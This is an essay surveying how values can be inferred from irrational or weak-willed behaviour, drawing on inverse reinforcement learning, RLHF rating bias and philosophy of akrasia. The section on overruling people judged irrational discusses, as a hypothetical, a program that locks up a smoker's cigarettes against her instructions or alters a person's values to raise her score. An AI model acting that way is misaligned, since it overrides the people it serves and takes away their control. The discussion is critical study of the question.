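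The same reasoning can show which opportunities are good for her. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin imagine that a coin has just come up heads three times. She can choose a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, worth $105 on average, or one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails, worth $102.50. She takes the second, which favors tails. On a new coin, with one prize in each bet reduced by a dollar, she would take the better bet, worth $104.50. She would therefore be better off with the new coin, although she might well choose the old one because she thinks she can predict it.

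All of this requires assuming that she values a dollar equally whichever way the coin lands. A critic could say that she makes no mistake and simply enjoys betting on a change. That would fit her bets perfectly, so rejecting it takes a judgment about what people could sensibly want. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgment, whereas many people would dispute an observer's opinion about cigarettes. The inference still depends on a normative assumption, but relying on one that people agree on is real progress.

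The method also works for beliefs about oneself. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who bets on what she will order at a later meal. If she is hungry when she bets, she bets on a full entree, and if not, on an appetizer. Her actual order depends only on how hungry she is at the meal. They call this projection bias, since she underestimates how much a change in her state will change her preferences. They cite an experiment by Giordano and colleagues in which heroin addicts put a money value on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose valued it significantly less than those who were deprived, although the future situation was the same for both.

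An observer could similarly ask the smoker each morning to bet on whether she will smoke that evening. The stake would have to be too small to affect whether she smokes. If she keeps betting that she will abstain, and keeps losing, she probably misjudges herself, although she may be betting on abstinence to encourage herself.

If a smoker bets that she will smoke and wins, her bet reveals no false belief. She may be weak-willed in Davidson's sense, but someone who was happy to smoke would bet the same way. Bets can therefore show that a smoker is naive about herself, but not which of her options she values.

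Kőszegi and Rabin also point out that choices would not be a complete guide to well-being even if people were perfectly rational. A woman who always shares her food when asked may enjoy giving, or she may share only because refusing would make her feel guilty, and be happier if nobody asked. Seeing her share does not distinguish these cases, and seeing whether she avoids people who might ask would not always help, since avoiding them could make her feel guilty too.

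### The principle of charity

The judgment that nobody has a basic taste for betting on changes in coin flips is an example of what philosophers call the principle of charity. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must assume that a stranger is mostly right about the world and mostly consistent, because otherwise he could not tell whether she had a false belief or he had misunderstood her words. David Lewis's version explicitly covers desires too. The interpreter should attribute to the stranger the beliefs and desires he thinks someone with her life and evidence ought to have.

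Charity rules out the anti-greedy and indifferent readings of the smoker. But charity about her rationality favors the greedy reading, on which she does what she wants at every moment. To reject that reading, the observer has to be charitable about her desires and assume they are typical of people in her position. Such people don't usually have a basic desire to tell a doctor that they long to quit.

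The two kinds of charity conflict over the cigarettes themselves. If the observer assumes she is rational, he will conclude that she values smoking. If he assumes she wants what he thinks she has good reason to want, he will conclude that she values her health and is failing to protect it. The principle doesn't determine how much weight to give each assumption, so an observer who would gladly trade some years of life for cigarettes may well reach a different conclusion from one who would not.

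Davidson thought that interpreters must be charitable, because a creature would have no beliefs or desires if no interpretation could make its behavior largely reasonable. If he was right, the anti-greedy and indifferent readings would not be interpretations of a person, and an observer could dismiss them without further evidence. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which implies only that the observer cannot learn the principle of charity by watching the person. But the principle would not settle the case of the smoker, because a person whose behavior is largely reasonable can still make a mistake every evening.

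### Looking at how a person decides

Two people can make the same choice by different procedures. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of 990 possible hands, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand takes the money.

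She may want to win money, in which case she looked at the cards, worked out that she was almost certain to win, and called. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she inferred from his behavior that he must have the tens, and called to lose. In this hand, the reward functions for money and for love are exact opposites, and Alice is rational under either explanation.

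If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to learn why she called, even if programs with different goals would make the same call. In the program for money, a function estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and she calls if the estimate is above one half. In the program for love, a different function estimates the same chance from Bob's behavior, and she calls if the estimate is below one half.

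However, the observer would be relying on the names in the code. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and the parts of a human brain have no names. Philosophers call the problem of connecting internal symbols to what they stand for "symbol grounding". Experiments can help. If the observer changed Alice's cards and the variable rose whenever her hand improved, he would have good evidence that it tracked her chance of winning.

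That would still not show that she wants to win. A skeptic could say that she wants to lose and that the rule "call if the number is high" is her mistaken way of trying to do so. This explanation is perverse, but it is the same double reversal that the theorem allows for behavior, and the code contains no separate entry for what she wants. To reject it, the observer has to assume that she has a procedure that reliably leads to winning because she wants to win.

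In practice, an observer could learn a lot by watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but add that people already make many normative assumptions when they interpret one another this way. Even a complete account of how the smoker decides may not show whether her plans or her cravings represent her values.

### Asking people what they regret

A more direct approach is to ask people which of their own choices were mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to report which standard rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When participants broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule.

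This is better evidence of a mistake than an observer's opinion, because the participants endorsed the standard and corrected their choices themselves. The approach worked partly because a rule about lotteries can be stated exactly. The smoker has no such rule for how much risk a given amount of pleasure is worth.

Her reports of regret can still count as evidence. Suppose 90 percent of smokers who value quitting would tell a doctor they regret smoking, and 30 percent of those who value smoking would say the same to avoid a lecture. If she says she regrets it, that triples the odds that she values quitting. Saying it to the same doctor ten times adds little, since someone who said it to avoid a lecture would keep saying it. An anonymous survey would be more informative.

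But nobody can measure the 90 percent and the 30 percent without already knowing which smokers value quitting, so the observer has to assume something about when people are sincere.

Anyone who infers values from what people say about themselves has to decide which reports to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as question order, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A smoker may regret last night's cigarette at breakfast and feel differently after dinner. Her report would be most convincing if she said, as she lit up, that she shouldn't be smoking, because a later change of mood couldn't explain her regret. She could still be saying what she thinks a smoker ought to say.

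### Experiments on the person

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a computer system could detect a user's bias by changing what happens to her. The user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. She updates her beliefs after each result, which she may misperceive. The system observes her choices but not their results.

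Suppose a buyer is choosing between two cold remedies, one that works 60 percent of the time and one that works 20 percent of the time. She notices only 30 percent of the successes and mistakes 80 percent of the failures for successes. The remedies therefore seem to her to work 50 and 70 percent of the time, so she comes to prefer the worse one. An unbiased buyer whose remedies really worked 50 and 70 percent of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching their choices can distinguish two such buyers. In their simulations, trained classifiers guessed right half the time, as did the best possible rule. An observer who could also see whether the remedies worked could eventually tell the buyers apart.

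In that example, the buyer's error rate is constant. With confirmation bias, the more confident she is in a remedy, the more of its failures she mistakes for successes. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could detect this bias, but they show that an experiment can. In the experiment, the system makes the user's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user notices the failures and gives up the option, while a biased user mistakes them for successes and keeps choosing it.

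In one simulation, the user starts with an estimate of 83 percent for her favorite option and 33 and 38 percent for the others. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate for her favorite falls to 23 percent, while a biased user who interprets every failure as a success raises hers to 95 percent. The user's next choice then nearly always reveals whether she is biased, with the two possible error rates adding up to no more than 10 percent. If the system lets the user choose freely throughout, the test takes 27 rounds.

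The simulated bias was extreme. At an estimate of 83 percent, the user correctly recognized only about 3 failures in 10,000. Weaker biases were harder to detect, and 600 rounds were sometimes not enough. The test can also miss a constant bias. If a user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, she sees forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

Biechy and colleagues did not test the method on people, and they say even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use. They also say developers should never fabricate outcomes, and they recommend low-stakes studies with consenting participants.

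The test also depends on an assumption about values, which is that both kinds of user want the option to succeed. A woman who keeps buying a useless remedy because her brother makes it would look biased, even though she may know that it doesn't work.

Experiments cannot get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, since it assumes an observer who already knows how they would all turn out. Real observers know much less, so they can still learn a lot from experiments. Suppose the smoker agrees to try a drug that removes her craving, and she stops smoking. One observer concludes that the drug removed an obstacle to what she valued all along. Another concludes that it took away the pleasure of satisfying the craving, which she valued. They agree about everything she did and would do, so to settle their disagreement they would have to decide whether satisfying a craving is part of what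 she values or only an obstacle to it.

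## What happens when the assumed bias is wrong

No assumption about how people plan will be exactly right, so an observer needs to know how much harm a wrong one does. He can't learn this just from how well his model predicts behavior. Suppose a student revises every evening for 99 days and takes an exam on the hundredth. In one model, she revises because she enjoys it, and the predictions are wrong only about the last day. In a second model, she revises in order to pass, which is correct, but the model underestimates her stamina and predicts an evening off every week, so it is wrong about 14 days. An observer who chooses the model with fewer errors will be wrong about what she wants.

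If the university cancels the exam and passes everyone, the first model wrongly predicts that she will keep revising. Observing a hundred more students like her wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the first model would fit better by the same margin each time. The observer has to look for unusual days when a person with her goals would behave differently from someone who simply enjoyed revising.

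### A known bias can help

A person's bias can make her values easier to infer if the observer knows exactly what the bias is. *Human irrationality* simulates a driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are traveling, without losing speed. Its four reward functions for her differ only in how much she cares about her speed. When she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whichever reward function she has. When she plans only three or five steps ahead, she merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot she overtakes by driving off the road. Her short-sightedness makes her driving depend on her values, so an observer who knows how far ahead she plans can learn something about them.

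| Steps she plans ahead | Typical probability given to her true reward function | Similarity of inferred and true rewards | Score from following the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.86 |

With four candidates, the observer would get 25 percent by guessing. The last two columns come from a second method, which estimates a single set of rewards. A similarity of 1 means the inferred rewards have the right proportions, and a score of 1 means perfect driving. In the bottom row, the inferred rewards have little in common with the true ones, yet a car that followed them would still score 0.86.

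In randomly generated decision problems, every simulated bias except one revealed more about a person's values than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength of the bias. The exception was a bias that makes people weigh losses and gains unequally.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than making no inference at all. The researchers measured an observer's error by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the truth. When they had observers assume Boltzmann errors in people who were biased in other ways, the observers could end up with a higher log loss than if they had kept their initial beliefs. The same thing happened to the undecided observer who assumed β = 1 for the smoker who values quitting. Ten evenings of smoking raised the observer's log loss from 0.69 to 10.

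However, the observer may not need to get the bias exactly right. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann errors. An observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, treating a person who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps as someone who discounted steeply, also did much better than the Boltzmann observer in many of them.

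### When a better model gives better values

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in an observer's model of a person always leads to only a small error in the rewards the observer infers. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90 percent of the time is about 0.5.

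Their first result is discouraging. When actions lie on a continuous scale, then for any assumed model and any set of observations, someone could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have very different rewards from those the observer infers. We can picture their example as a person setting a dial between 0 and 1. The observer sees a single setting of 1 and infers that she likes high settings. She actually likes low ones, but wildly overrates a tiny range around 1. Her behavior as a whole still fits the model because the range is so narrow that she hardly ever chooses from it.

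Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her quirk has to coincide with the very actions that the observer happened to see. They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D is the divergence between what she does and what the model predicts for someone with her true rewards, averaged over the situations she meets, and c measures how strongly the probabilities of her actions respond to her rewards. The result holds only if both the person and the model satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that breaks this condition, because going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

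To apply the bound to the smoker, suppose abstaining is worth 1 more to her than smoking, but a craving adds a fixed amount to the appeal of smoking each time she chooses between them. The observer assumes Boltzmann errors with β = 1 and does not know about the craving.

| Strength of the craving | Evenings on which she abstains | Divergence D | Inferred advantage of abstaining (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
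| 0 | 73% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 5% | 1.07 | −3 |

In the second row, if the advantage of abstaining must lie between 0 and 2, then c is about 0.1 and the theorem limits the error to about 0.28. The actual error is 0.2. The error grows steadily with the craving, but by the third row the observer thinks she is indifferent, and with any stronger craving he gets her preference backward. He can't tell which row he is in without knowing D, and he can't calculate D without knowing her true rewards.

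The bounds can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues give a formula for how much divergence an error about the discount factor can cause. Suppose there are two actions, no reward is larger than 1, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.97. The formula then guarantees only that D is below about 67.

Their experiments were more reassuring than these numbers. In simulations with false beliefs, short-sightedness and incomplete learning, small errors in the model of the person's behavior came with small errors in the inferred rewards. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier. Here the observer had to infer the reward from their play, which meant locating the landing pad. They trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the observer a model that mixed near-perfect play with this imitation.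 The larger the share of imitation, the more accurately the observer located the pad.

This is evidence that real human errors don't always ruin the inference. But each change to the model in that experiment moved it directly toward how the players actually behaved when aiming for a known target. Someone modeling a smoker doesn't know which direction that is, and could improve the predictions just as much by assuming she likes cigarettes more.

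### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the assumed planner are harmless even with unlimited data. An observer assumes that a person uses planner f, but she actually uses planner g. The observer then infers a reward function that would make f produce her behavior. By one standard, the error is harmless if this reward function always ranks all possible plans in the same order as her true reward function.

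Suppose that f meets this standard when there is no error. Skalse and Abate prove that the error is then harmless exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)),

where t is some way of altering a reward function that leaves its ranking of plans unchanged. In other words, she must behave as the assumed planner would if her rewards had changed in a way that doesn't matter.

We can use this criterion to test the Boltzmann model. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number preserves the ranking of plans and has the same effect on Boltzmann choices as changing β. The only other changes that preserve the ranking are reward shaping and changes that average out over the possible next states, and neither affects Boltzmann choices. So the observer can be wrong about a person's β and still rank her plans correctly, provided that her real β is the same in every situation.

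Skalse and Abate also consider a lower standard, which requires only that the inferred rewards give the right best plans. Their criterion implies that the Boltzmann model meets this standard if, in every situation, the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Many systematic biases satisfy this condition, but the gym member who exercises on 27 percent of her visits does not, and neither does the smoker who values quitting and smokes on most evenings.

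It is riskier to assume a perfect planner. A perfect planner behaves the same after any change to the rewards that leaves the best plans unchanged, so only a perfect planner passes the test, and by this criterion the assumption has no margin for error.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much harm a wrong assumption can do. It uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two of them rank all plans the same way and 1 when one is the exact opposite of the other. Skalse and Abate object to the plain numerical distance that Hong and colleagues use because it can be tiny between reward functions that rank plans in opposite orders. If one reward function makes abstaining better than smoking by 0.01 and another makes it worse by 0.01, the numbers are almost the same but lead to opposite advice. They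 also note that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can cause very large errors in the rewards inferred by inverse reinforcement learning. One of the parameters they study is the discount factor, and a small error in it can compound over time. Suppose a woman is just willing to give up 10 units of enjoyment now for a comfortable retirement in 30 years. If her discount factor is 0.95 a year, the retirement must be worth about 47 to her when it comes. An observer who assumes 0.97 will infer a value of about 25. If a trip around the world when she retires would be worth 30 to her, he will wrongly advise her to spend her savings on the trip.

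The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they cover different cases. Hong and colleagues describe the average outcome when the rewards have a simple, known form and the observer is missing only a few numbers, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate cover every reward function that the observer has not ruled out in advance. Inferring what a person values in life is closer to the second case.

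### Biased ratings of language models

Developers of language models rely on an assumption about human error when they train on people's preferences. They show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The probability that a person prefers the first reply is usually taken to be

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))),

which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. Developers typically use one fixed β for all raters and all questions.

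Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue that this is a poor assumption because people's mistakes often go in the same direction. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

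Suppose three raters in four prefer the mistaken answer. The reward model will score it 1.10 above the correct one if β = 1, and 2.20 above if β = 0.5. Choosing a different fixed β changes only the size of the gap, so the mistaken answer always scores higher.

Horter and colleagues instead give each rating its own β. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates D_f, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating then gets

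β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D_f))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A rating with a 30 percent chance of bias therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 50 percent chance gets 0.05. If those are the values for the one correct rating and the three mistaken ones, the reward model scores the correct answer about 2.6 higher, because one trusted rating counts for more than three distrusted ones.

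They tested this on questions with two possible answers each, designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of the comparisons. The table shows how often a language model gave the unbiased answer after training. Before training, it did so 42.4 percent of the time.

| Biased ratings for each correct one | Fixed β of 1 | β set for each rating |
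|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased ratings for each correct one, setting β to other fixed values worked about as badly as setting it to 1, and so did choosing values at random. A second language model improved from 45.8 to 60.0 percent when trained with the new method. The training did not significantly change the first model's score on a separate truthfulness test.

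The judge has to look at the rater's choice, not just the question. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, setting β by how likely the question was to provoke bias gave 9.4 percent unbiased answers, no better than a fixed β. Setting it by the choice alone gave 54.6 percent. This matches the arithmetic, since a β based only on the question is the same for correct and mistaken ratings of that question.

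The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, the method beat a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four where its accuracy was below 55 percent, the gain was at most 1 point. A judge that overestimates people's rationality would presumably miss many biased ratings and leave them at full weight. Horter and colleagues note that language models pick up human biases in training, so a judge may share the bias it is meant to detect. They expect recognizing a bias to be easier for a language model than avoiding it.

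These effects are large, but every question had an answer that the researchers could call correct. They used such answers to choose k and θ, and to correct the judge where it systematically got the direction of a bias wrong. Like the bets on coin flips, the method therefore relies on a normative assumption that few people would dispute.

The method also needs some correct ratings. If every rater chose the mistaken answer, a low β would weaken the evidence but not reverse it, and the reward model would still score that answer higher.

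Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in using a language model to infer that people don't mean what they chose. Their defense is that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That limit is reasonable for a reward model, which only determines how much a rating counts, but a program that acts on someone's behalf can also act against her choices.

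### Overruling people judged irrational

A program designed only to raise a weak-willed person's score, as measured by her own values, would do best by taking control of her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that it could also raise her score by changing her so that she pursues those values perfectly.

Even a perfectly rational person may not be safe from having her values changed. Suppose a woman's best possible life would score 6 out of 10 by her own values, and the program could make her long to hum a certain tune. Humming is easy, so her life would then score 10 by her new values. Humming would also barely interfere with anything else she does, so her life would still score 5.98 by her old values. If the program assigns a 1 percent chance to the new longing being what she really values, changing her has an expected score of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 5.98 = 6.02, slightly more than the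 6 from leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a small probability.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) argues that a robot serving a person's preferences as well as possible should not blindly obey her if she is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own conclusion the darker side of this argument. A robot that always obeys the smoker has to help her buy cigarettes even if she would be better off without them. Allowing it to disobey for her own good would also allow it to lock her in the house.

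Horter and colleagues cite evidence that in some circumstances people prefer machines to follow the intention behind an instruction instead of its exact wording. But a robot infers that intention using a model that may be wrong, and a wrong model can make the robot very confident in its inference.

Suppose a program helps many smokers, all of whom tell it to leave their cigarettes alone. The program is 99 percent sure that each of them values quitting, but only 60 percent of them do. Over ten evenings, each smoker gains 1 point for every evening that matches her values and loses 1 for every evening that doesn't. The average score is −2 if the program obeys and 2 if it locks the cigarettes up. With these numbers, the program should disobey even though it is badly overconfident.

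But the calculation leaves out how much people mind being overruled. If each evening of being overruled also lowers a smoker's score by 0.5, locking up the cigarettes averages −3, and obeying is better. The program would still disobey, because with its 99 percent confidence it calculates an expected score of 4.8 from locking them up and −9.8 from obeying. To decide correctly, it would need information about both how much people mind being overruled and how often its own model is wrong.

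A designer could avoid some of this by letting the program lock up the cigarettes only when the smoker asks, and requiring it to return them when she asks for them back. But the smoker might ask in the morning to have them locked up until the next day, then demand them back that evening. A rule to obey her would not be enough to determine which request the program should follow.

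## Reading moral values from flawed conduct

A smoker mostly harms herself, so an observer can infer what she values largely without bringing in his own morals. That is harder with Nora, who tells everyone that lying is wrong, criticizes colleagues who do it, and lies several times a week. Her lies are evidence that she doesn't value honesty, despite what she says. Her condemnation of lying is some evidence that she does, but she would have a reason to condemn it even if she didn't value honesty, because people tend to trust someone who condemns lying.

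The philosopher R. M. Hare would have judged Nora's values by her lies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he thought the surest way to learn a person's moral principles was to study what the person did. This view applies the idea of revealed preference to morals. He also held that anyone who sincerely accepts that she ought to tell the truth will do so whenever she is physically and psychologically able to. On Hare's view, either Nora can't help lying or she uses "wrong" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, to mean what most people would call wrong.

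The usual objection is that people can give in to temptation without losing control. J. L. Austin imagined a diner at a college high table who calmly takes two segments of a dessert cut into one segment per person, perhaps against his principles. If Austin is right that this happens, Nora may mean what she says.

### Four readings of a liar

| Reading | What Nora values | Why she lies | How a friend could help |
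|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Honesty | She gives in, though she thinks each lie wrong as she tells it | Help her resist |
| False belief | Not harming people | She thinks her lies are harmless | Tell her about the harm |
| Indifference | Being thought honest | Lying is convenient and she expects to get away with it | Warn other people |
| Exceptions | Honesty, except when the truth would be cruel | She thinks these lies are justified | Leave her alone |

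Different lies may need different readings. Suppose the observer notes 60 occasions in a month when a lie would have been convenient.

| What the truth would have done | Occasions | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt the listener's feelings | 20 | 18 |
| Embarrassed Nora | 20 | 11 |
| Cost Nora money | 20 | 1 |

Nora lied on half of these occasions, so an observer who ignored the differences between them would think she didn't care whether she lied. The separate rows suggest instead that she makes an exception for kind lies, lies out of weakness when she faces embarrassment, and has firm scruples about money. However, the last row also fits someone who cares only about her reputation, since people are more likely to check what she says about money.

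The exceptions reading is easy to abuse. "Never lie, except on the 30 occasions when Nora did" fits her record perfectly, just as the greedy reading fitted everything the smoker did. An exception is more believable if Nora stated it before she needed it and accepts it when she is the one deceived. If she is glad to learn that a friend lied about her singing to spare her feelings, she probably thinks kind lies are acceptable, but if she is furious, she may be making exceptions only for herself.

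### Guilt, concealment, excuses and repair

Guilt seems to be evidence of weak will, but people can feel guilty about things they don't care about very much. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly describes Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book. It is freezing outside and she wants to finish writing her novel, so she doesn't go to the post office. She feels guilty, and she would not commit a more serious breach of trust, but she doesn't care enough about this promise to make the trip. Nora may be like Mary. If so, she does value honesty, but only a little, and her lies are consistent with that.

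Some people also feel guilty whatever they do. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, quotes Mark Twain's complaint that he felt guilty on every pretext, most of all when he had no reason to. An observer should therefore check how Nora feels after telling awkward truths. If she feels guilty after 80 percent of her lies but only 10 percent of her awkward truths, her guilt is related to lying, but if the rate is 80 percent for both, the observer can't infer from her guilt how she regards honesty.

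All liars hide the truth from the person they deceive, so this concealment is uninformative. It is more useful to know whether Nora hides her lies from everyone else. Someone who thought her lies were justified could tell a friend about them. If Nora never does, it is less likely that she sees her lies as justified exceptions, but she could be hiding them out of shame or to protect her reputation.

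Nora's excuses are hard to interpret for a different reason. She would say "It would only have upset him" if she believed in kind lies, but she might also tell herself that after giving in. Holton notes that people often deceive themselves about their own morals, and that in the documented cases they persuade themselves that something dubious is fine, because nearly everyone wants to see themselves as moral. The philosopher Alison McIntyre, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that a person who gives in while admitting she is wrong is typically more rational than one who talks herself out of her principles. If so, a Nora who makes no excuses may look worse but be clearer about what she values.

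Repairing a wrong is stronger evidence of a person's values, depending on what she repairs. Suppose she tells a client that a report is finished, then stays up all night to finish it. She may care about the client, or she may be afraid of getting caught. If she instead tells the client that she lied, when he would never have found out, it is much harder to believe that she doesn't care. She could still be confessing to win admiration for her candor, but that is less plausible if she tells only the client and loses his business.

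Nora might also copy her manager into every email about deadlines so that she can't lie about them. That would suggest she knows she is weak and wants to be honest, unless someone has recently caught her lying and she needs to win back trust. Commitments she makes in secret would be better evidence.

To test whether Nora is acting on a false belief, the observer could tell her about some harm she has done. Perhaps she praised a colleague's poor work for a year, so he never improved and lost his job. If she had thought such praise was harmless, she should now stop. But she might also stop if her problem was weak will, because a vivid example can strengthen a person's resolve.

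None of this evidence is decisive, because each inference assumes something about how honest and dishonest people behave. Someone could claim that Nora values dishonesty and that all her confessions are mistakes, since reversing both her values and the planner that turns them into actions would leave her behavior the same. Still, if she confesses when she could have gone undetected, secretly limits her own opportunities to lie, and stops lying when she learns of the harm, an observer who makes ordinary assumptions about people can be fairly sure that she cares about honesty.

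### Could she have told the truth?

The weak-will reading assumes that Nora could have told the truth. On the common view, weakness differs from compulsion because a weak person could have resisted the urge. In 1977 the philosopher Gary Watson accepted that people knowingly act against their better judgment, but argued that this way of distinguishing the two is unjustified.

It is hard to explain why Nora didn't resist if she thought the lie was wrong and was able to tell the truth. If she decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, she no longer thought that telling the truth was the better course, so she didn't act against her judgment. If she underestimated the effort she needed, she made a mistake about herself. If neither is true, she seems to have been unable to resist, which the common view would call compulsion.

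Watson proposed comparing Nora with other people instead. A weak person has failed to develop normal capacities for self-control, and a compelled person has a desire too strong for even those capacities to overcome. Suppose Nora can resist an urge of strength 3 and a person with normal self-control can resist one of strength 5. She gives in to an urge of 4 through weakness and to an urge of 7 through compulsion, although she could not have resisted either. To classify her lies, an observer has to know what other people can resist and decide which capacities to count as normal, as well as watch her. In an office where everyone lies to avoid embarrassment, he might set a low standard for normal self-control.

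Critics have resisted the conclusion that weak and compelled people lack control in the same sense. *Weakness and compulsion* defends the common-sense view that we excuse compulsive people to the extent that they cannot choose what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson himself had suggested another difference in 1975. People normally act on a desire to satisfy it, but someone acting compulsively only wants to get rid of it. The observer could therefore ask Nora whether she would still have a use for the lie if she could make the urge go away without lying. Her lying looks more like compulsion if she wants only relief, and like ordinary temptation if she still wants her boss to think well of her.

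The distinction affects what an observer can infer about her values from her lies. If she could have told the truth on the 11 occasions when she lied out of embarrassment, those lies suggest some limit to how much she cares about honesty, or to how well she acts on it. If she couldn't, they don't show how much she cares, and the observer should set them aside. She told the truth on nine other embarrassing occasions, so she is sometimes able to, but that doesn't prove she was able to on the other 11.

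### When the lapse is better than the principle

So far, the weak-will reading has treated Nora's judgment as the standard and her lies as the errors. Huckleberry Finn is the best-known case against assuming this. In Twain's novel, Huck has helped his friend Jim escape from slavery. Everyone Huck grew up with regards an escaped slave as stolen property, so he comes to think he has committed a theft, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck can't go through with it. He tells them the man is white, then despises himself for being weak.

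Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, interprets Huck's failure to turn in Jim, who is escaping slavery, as weakness of will that leads him to do the right thing. Every reason Huck can think of favors turning Jim in, and he has only a feeling against it. A program that identified Huck's values with his considered judgment, and tried to help him live up to them, would have helped him hand Jim over and corrected his lie to the slave hunters.

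Arpaly developed the general argument in a 2000 article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote there that "An agent's best judgment is just another belief." Her example is Emily, who has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless and sad, has little talent for the work, and is unlike the students who do well at it. Whenever she thinks about leaving, she discounts these feelings and decides to stay. If she quits one day on impulse, she acts against her judgment but in line with most of what she believes and wants. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a stronger claim from one of Arpaly's books, that following one's best judgment can be significantly irrational when defying it would be only trivially irrational.

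Defenders of the traditional view may be right that Emily still reasons badly, because she ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do, but this objection concerns how well she reasons. An observer who wants to know what is important to her needs only the point both sides accept, that her conclusion can be wrong.

It is less clear what Huck values. Arpaly contrasts two accounts. In the first, he is just squeamish and can't bear to see a man in chains, so he is a racist boy who has done something good by accident. In the second, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their weeks together, without ever putting this into words. She prefers the second, partly because Huck is surprised to find himself apologizing to Jim, when nobody in his society would apologize to a slave. Further conduct could help decide between the accounts. A squeamish boy might betray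 Jim in a letter because he would not have to watch, while a boy who saw Jim as a person would find even that hard.

Holton thinks that both accounts get Huck's state of mind wrong. About ten years after writing the novel, Twain performed the episode on a reading tour and added some lines, including one in which Huck says he couldn't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If so, Huck doesn't act against his judgment, because by then he has no judgment about what is right. Holton also argues that Huck knows that he and Jim trust each other, so he has some grounds for thinking it good to protect Jim.

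The added lines are good evidence of how Twain understood the scene, at least by the time of the tour. Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. She also gives the more ordinary example of a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates. Holton's reading also raises the possibility that Nora hasn't made up her mind about lying.

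Feelings can also be worse guides than principles. In Bennett's example, a sick child screams and clings to his mother when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gave in to her sympathy, she would keep him from the help he needs. Bennett thinks people should revise their principles in light of their sympathies, but he refuses to give his own sympathies "a blank cheque".

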